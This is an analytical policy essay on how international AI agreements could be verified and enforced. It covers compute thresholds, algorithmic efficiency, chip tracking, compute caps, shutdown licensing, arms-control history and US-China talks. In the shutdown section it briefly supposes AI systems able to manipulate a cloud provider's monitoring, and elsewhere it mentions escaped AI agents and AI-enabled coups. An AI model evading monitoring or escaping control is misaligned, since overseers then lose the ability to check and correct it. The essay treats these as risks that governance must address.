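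The rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain. A post on the forum LessWrong, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests that developers catching up with an existing model improve efficiency sixtyfold a year. One commenter objected that the result depends heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. The table compares the two estimates with a slower, threefold rate. It holds chip speed constant, although newer chips will also be faster.

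| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| Sixfold | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
| Sixtyfold | 29,000 | 480 | 8 |

Within two years at the sixfold rate, the run drops below the scale that Baker and colleagues set out to verify. After three years it needs 134 chips, just six more than one of the 128-chip groups that are meant to make large training runs impractical.

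Recent evidence suggests that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is already too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than this to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute these models used. A developer could therefore have stayed under that limit and still produced some of the year's leading models.

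The next day, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, would make better algorithms public on the assumption that governments monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, and that the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ to match it.

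Both could be right, depending on how much compute the first really dangerous capability requires. Kaplan also describes compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it for the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. A secret project with few chips would struggle to discover those methods but could copy them if they leaked. Verifying an agreement by monitoring chips therefore depends partly on how well the leading developers protect their algorithms.

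Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement can keep a fixed capability permanently out of reach. They think verification should instead oversee frontier AI, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before those capabilities spread. This aim is more modest than controlling uranium and much better supported by the numbers.

### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Tracking also has to cover chips that leave the legal market. In December 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, told the US Senate that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). That shows export controls are being evaded, but it isn't strong evidence against a verified agreement, under which countries would register chips and let inspectors count them. The amount of smuggling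 that an agreement could withstand would fall every year, though. At eight chips to a server, a 29,000-chip run fills about 3,600 servers, while an 800-chip run fills only 100.

Western governments cannot trace China's own chips from the factory without Chinese cooperation. China still has few of them. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. But the chips are good enough for commercial use. DeepSeek says Huawei's Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

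An agreement would need inspectors at Chinese chip factories as well as those that supply Nvidia. It would also need to cover many chip owners besides the frontier AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

### What could an agreement measure instead?

The simplest fix is to lower the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, says the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. At a sixfold yearly gain, however, a tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. The lower threshold would also cover more models than inspectors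 could examine closely. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028.

Another option is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would cross each limit only once it was better able to understand and monitor its models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but notes that this one leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A model could become much more dangerous at that stage without any change in its pretraining loss. Direct tests of dangerous abilities avoid this problem, but Scher and Thiergart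 consider the science of these tests immature. Inspectors can also test only the models they know about, so they would still have to track chips.

A limit on training runs also misses the compute used to run finished models, some of which developers now use to build the next ones. Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of the company's work on developing new models (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) therefore proposes limiting all the compute that a company uses to improve capabilities. Companies would log every job and publish the totals, and an independent auditor would check them. The rest of the compute could go to customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

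This approach tolerates errors better than a ban on single runs does. Larsen and Dean think that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant 6% of a company's compute, the error for a company with 500,000 chips would be 30,000 chips, enough for the original 10²⁶ FLOP run. But under the 15% cap, the same company would spend at most 21% of its compute on capabilities, about a third of the 64% in Larsen and Dean's example of a company without a cap.

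It is hard to decide which work counts toward the cap, and companies would have a strong incentive to describe capabilities research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would treat doubtful cases as capabilities activities, since wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than letting companies relabel their research. They admit that counting everything an AI company does would be simpler. Their narrower definition leaves room for safety research and outside use, but it would lead to more arguments about borderline projects. The cap would also not restrict work at a secret site outside the audited company.

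People can notice some of what meters miss. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff and could question them would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is plausible for a site with 29,000 chips and a large workforce, if states would admit inspectors at all, but much less so for 800 chips in an undeclared building. Verification there would depend on intelligence agencies and on someone in a small team deciding to talk.

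### Could governments switch AI off?

The simplest way to shut down a declared site is to cut its power. Scher and Thiergart note that a chip without power cannot be training a model, but they consider a general shutdown too disruptive except in an emergency or for a short period, because critical services may depend on AI. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier advised against using AI in critical infrastructure or anywhere else that would make a shutdown extremely disruptive. Governments will be less willing to cut the power the more widely they ignore that advice.

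Licensing could make the shutdown more precise. A regulator would give each chip permission to run for a set time or amount of work, and the chip would stop unless the regulator renewed it. This needs secure hardware that is still years away. States would also have to settle who controls the licences, since none would want its rival to be able to switch off its data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. That protects against abuse, but any one party could then delay a shutdown, and Hendrycks and colleagues want the response to be instant.

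A single country could begin with cloud liability, since it needs no treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that it would do little against AI systems able to manipulate the provider's monitoring. Providers also cannot always see what their customers are doing, especially under Confidential Computing, which is most often used to hide a customer's work from the provider. Liability rules would have to allow for this, or they would punish companies for missing activity they had promised not to inspect. Baker and colleagues suggest a duty to report, so that a provider's silence about a violation would count as a sign of complicity. Even a provider that reads no code can see who is renting 29,000 chips for 100 days and ask why, though a customer renting 800 would attract much less attention.

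## Would rival states accept an agreement, or build AI under joint public control?

Inspectors can check only the sites a government lets them enter. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend international agreements but don't explain why rivals would sign them.

States have signed arms control agreements for several reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) lists disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side, and finds that the Nixon administration combined these aims when it negotiated the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that the United States and the Soviet Union used arms control to protect their joint dominance. The United States and China could have a similar motive for keeping dangerous AI away from everyone else.

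Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful agreements are impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order and its rivals want to overturn it. The Cold War treaties are evidence against this claim, since the powers that signed them had opposed aims. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, also point out that with enough monitoring a state doesn't need to trust its rival's motives, because it can detect cheating and respond. They ask why states so rarely accept that much monitoring.

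### Why do rivals refuse inspections?

They argue that inspections strong enough to catch cheating may also expose military secrets. A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this can rule out a deal.

Suppose a state that arms in secret has a 10% chance of success. Success would be worth 400 and the attempt costs 5, so the state expects to gain 35 by cheating. A deal would save the two sides 60 between them, and the inspecting state can offer part of that saving as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapon is then obvious, or if inspectors detect a failed attempt. To deter cheating, the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it must be at least 35.

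| Chance that inspectors detect a failed attempt | Reward needed | Left for the inspecting state |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64 | Nothing, so there is no deal |
| 70% | 48 | 12 |
| 90% | 38 | 22 |

The inspecting state will keep the agreement only if its share is worth more to it than exploiting the secrets its inspectors learn. If those secrets are worth 10 to it at the middle of three inspection levels and 30 at the highest, only the middle level works. If they are worth 15 at the middle level instead, none of the three levels works.

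Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three very different cases. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War, even though it had no banned weapons to hide, because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to monitor Germany. During the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

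Inspecting AI could be riskier still. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, notes that monitors at a data centre might learn how quickly a state can mobilise computing power, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory trains its models. Knowing a training method would help a rival build better AI, an advantage it wouldn't get in missile building from knowing where a silo is.

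Daley also expects the problem to reinforce itself. A state that fears spying will limit access, which leaves its rival with doubts, and opponents of the agreement can use those doubts to demand more access. In 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state is complying and that let the inspected state check what they collect, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government.

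### Which treaties resemble an AI agreement?

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare 24 military technologies. They ask how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how much inspectors need to see. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use each technology, which affects how many unrelated secrets inspectors might learn.

| | Few uses | Widespread uses |
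|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: the superpowers signed SALT II in 1979 | Warships: the treaties of 1922 and 1930 relied on intelligence instead of inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states accepted intrusive inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty | Anti-satellite weapons: repeated talks failed |

Vaynman and Volpe place military AI in what they call the "dead zone" and expect efforts to control it to fail. The 2023 paper's comparison with uranium is therefore weakest on the most important point, which is how much inspections reveal about the rest of a country's armed forces or economy. A nuclear plant and a bomb programme can look alike, but inspectors in a nuclear plant learn little about either, while inspectors in an AI data centre could learn a great deal about both.

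This pessimism applies less to a limit on all large training runs, because inspectors would only have to determine how much compute went into a model, not whether it was military or civilian. But states would also have to give up civilian benefits, which the naval treaties did not require. The disclosure problem would also remain. Governments avoided it with battleships by relying on intelligence alone, but that would not work here because a run on 800 chips is much easier to hide.

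A treaty without verification is easier to sign but gives little protection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no standing inspection system, partly because the same equipment can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly kept making biological weapons. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

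### What could an agreement contain?

The least demanding agreement would set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. It would reveal few secrets but wouldn't slow anyone down. Governments could also share methods for testing models, which would make both sides' systems safer without limiting them.

Daley considers a stronger arrangement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let monitors check it. Both could keep developing AI without surprising each other. That would suit states that expect the race to continue. But a state that expected a lead to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

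Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted the most restrictive version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to move any group of more than about 16 top-end chips to a monitored site.

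At the chip speed used earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit, so small private machines pose little danger at first. But if training became six times as efficient, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in ten months. The draft therefore bans research that would make training much more efficient. This is its most intrusive provision, because inspectors would have to monitor researchers as well as machines. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

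### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

Hendrycks later put more weight on deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. Expecting this, no state would try. Unlike the approach in the 2023 paper, which relied on states agreeing with one another, this strategy can work between states that agree on almost nothing.

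*Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), from RAND, disputes the comparison between the sabotage strategy and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas a state relying on sabotage has to strike first, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. It could easily strike too early or too late. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developer has stored copies of its model elsewhere, and a missile strike on a data centre could start the war that the strategy is meant to prevent.

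Even an uncertain threat of sabotage could work, however. A government might hesitate to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that a rival could cripple. Fear of sabotage could also make inspections more attractive, because a state could use them to show that it wasn't seeking dominance. The strategy is more convincing as a reason to negotiate than as a substitute for an agreement, especially if efficient training makes secret projects too small to find.

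### What had governments agreed by December 2026?

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement closely matches one of the 2023 paper's suggestions. It required little of either country, since neither had proposed to let AI make that decision.

Talks between the US and China under Donald Trump began slowly. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). After a summit in Washington that month, they announced a channel for AI incidents and another dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new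 AI safety*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release at the November dialogue (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but his account left the scope unclear. He referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions", which would exclude many decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted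 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Checking compliance with the agreement would be very difficult. An outside observer can't easily tell whether an officer approved a strike or software launched it, and a government could remove the human from the process in wartime without changing any visible equipment. The agreement also doesn't address the race to develop AI. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

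Other governments have been more willing to discuss outside checks. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency.

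| Initiative | Commitment | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | None |
| US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Each side alerts the other to serious incidents | None announced |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Humans take part in military decisions that use AI | None announced |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Shared alerts and outside testing | Testing only "where appropriate", with no common risk limits |
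| UN framework, requested November 2026 | Not yet negotiated | Guterres wants independent oversight |
| Manchester Compact, planned for 2027 | Human oversight and disclosure of risks and incidents | Independent checks proposed, with no text agreed |

None of these gives one state the right to inspect another. The US–China measures are still useful because a warning about an escaped AI agent could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. They do more to limit the damage a race might cause than to reduce the pressure to race.

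### Would a joint project end the race?

The 2023 paper's model for public control is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many countries run together. A joint project with no rivals would have no competitive reason to skimp on precautions. But CERN's members don't have to stop their own physics research, and its discoveries give nobody a military advantage. An AI project would end the race only if its members closed their competing projects and could prevent new ones.

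*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would ban such work everywhere else and share the benefits of the consortium's work. This arrangement gives states more reason to join than a simple ban would, but it needs just as much verification, because a member could learn the consortium's methods and secretly use them at home.

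Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal for four institutions builds up to a joint project in stages:

1. National regulators would assess and approve large training runs.
2. An international agency would certify the regulators.
3. Countries without certified regulation would be unable to import advanced chips.
4. The United States and its allies would develop frontier AI in a partnership with companies.

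The chip rule gives importing countries a strong reason to cooperate, but it has less influence over China, which is building its own supply. An alliance without China would be another competitor in a race between states.

*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) considers an American-led organisation founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. Intelsat began under interim rules that gave the United States about 61% of the votes, and its members later negotiated a more equal arrangement. This shows that a leading country may share control if it keeps enough influence, and that a project can start before its members settle everything. But the Soviet Union stayed out for decades and helped to set up a competing network. A second satellite network did little harm, but a second project to build superintelligence would continue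 the race.

The Baruch Plan is a discouraging precedent. In this 1946 proposal, the United States called for international ownership of the most dangerous atomic activities. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The plan failed, and the arms race went ahead.

### Would public control be safer?

A government that could not secure agreement on an international project might take over its own AI companies instead. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a national project would intensify the race, because rivals would see it as a bid for military dominance. If they are right, a takeover meant to stop American companies from racing one another could start a contest between states, which the sceptics think does not yet exist.

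The Armstrong model only partly supports this argument. Suppose public control replaces five companies with two national projects and doubles the enmity between competitors, from 0.5 to 1. If the teams know nothing about capability and μ stays at 2, the probability of disaster falls from 20% to zero. But if the two states are more evenly matched than the companies were, so that μ falls to 1, the probability rises to 50%. Having fewer competitors helps, but the benefit can easily be lost if they are closely matched and hostile. The model also does not account for war.

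Public control could also concentrate power. A leader normally needs soldiers and officials to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that advanced AI could replace them, so that a few people with exclusive access to it could seize control of a state. A joint project can reduce this danger by requiring several governments to approve important decisions, but those governments could still use the AI together to dominate everyone else. Leaving AI with private companies doesn't remove the danger, since an executive might have the same exclusive access with less public scrutiny.

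Public ownership does not prevent carelessness either. Chernobyl and Challenger were both government projects, and at Chernobyl a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. The 2023 paper also counts Sverdlovsk as an accident that happened without much competition, which is doubtful because the laboratory was part of a Cold War weapons programme.

The 2023 paper replies that good organisations can operate dangerous technology safely. Its examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which governments often run. In these organisations, staff report mistakes and managers study them. Secrecy makes this harder, and a project guarding the world's most valuable algorithms would have a lot to keep secret. Foreign partners might help, because they would have their own reasons to report a fault that the host government wanted to hide.
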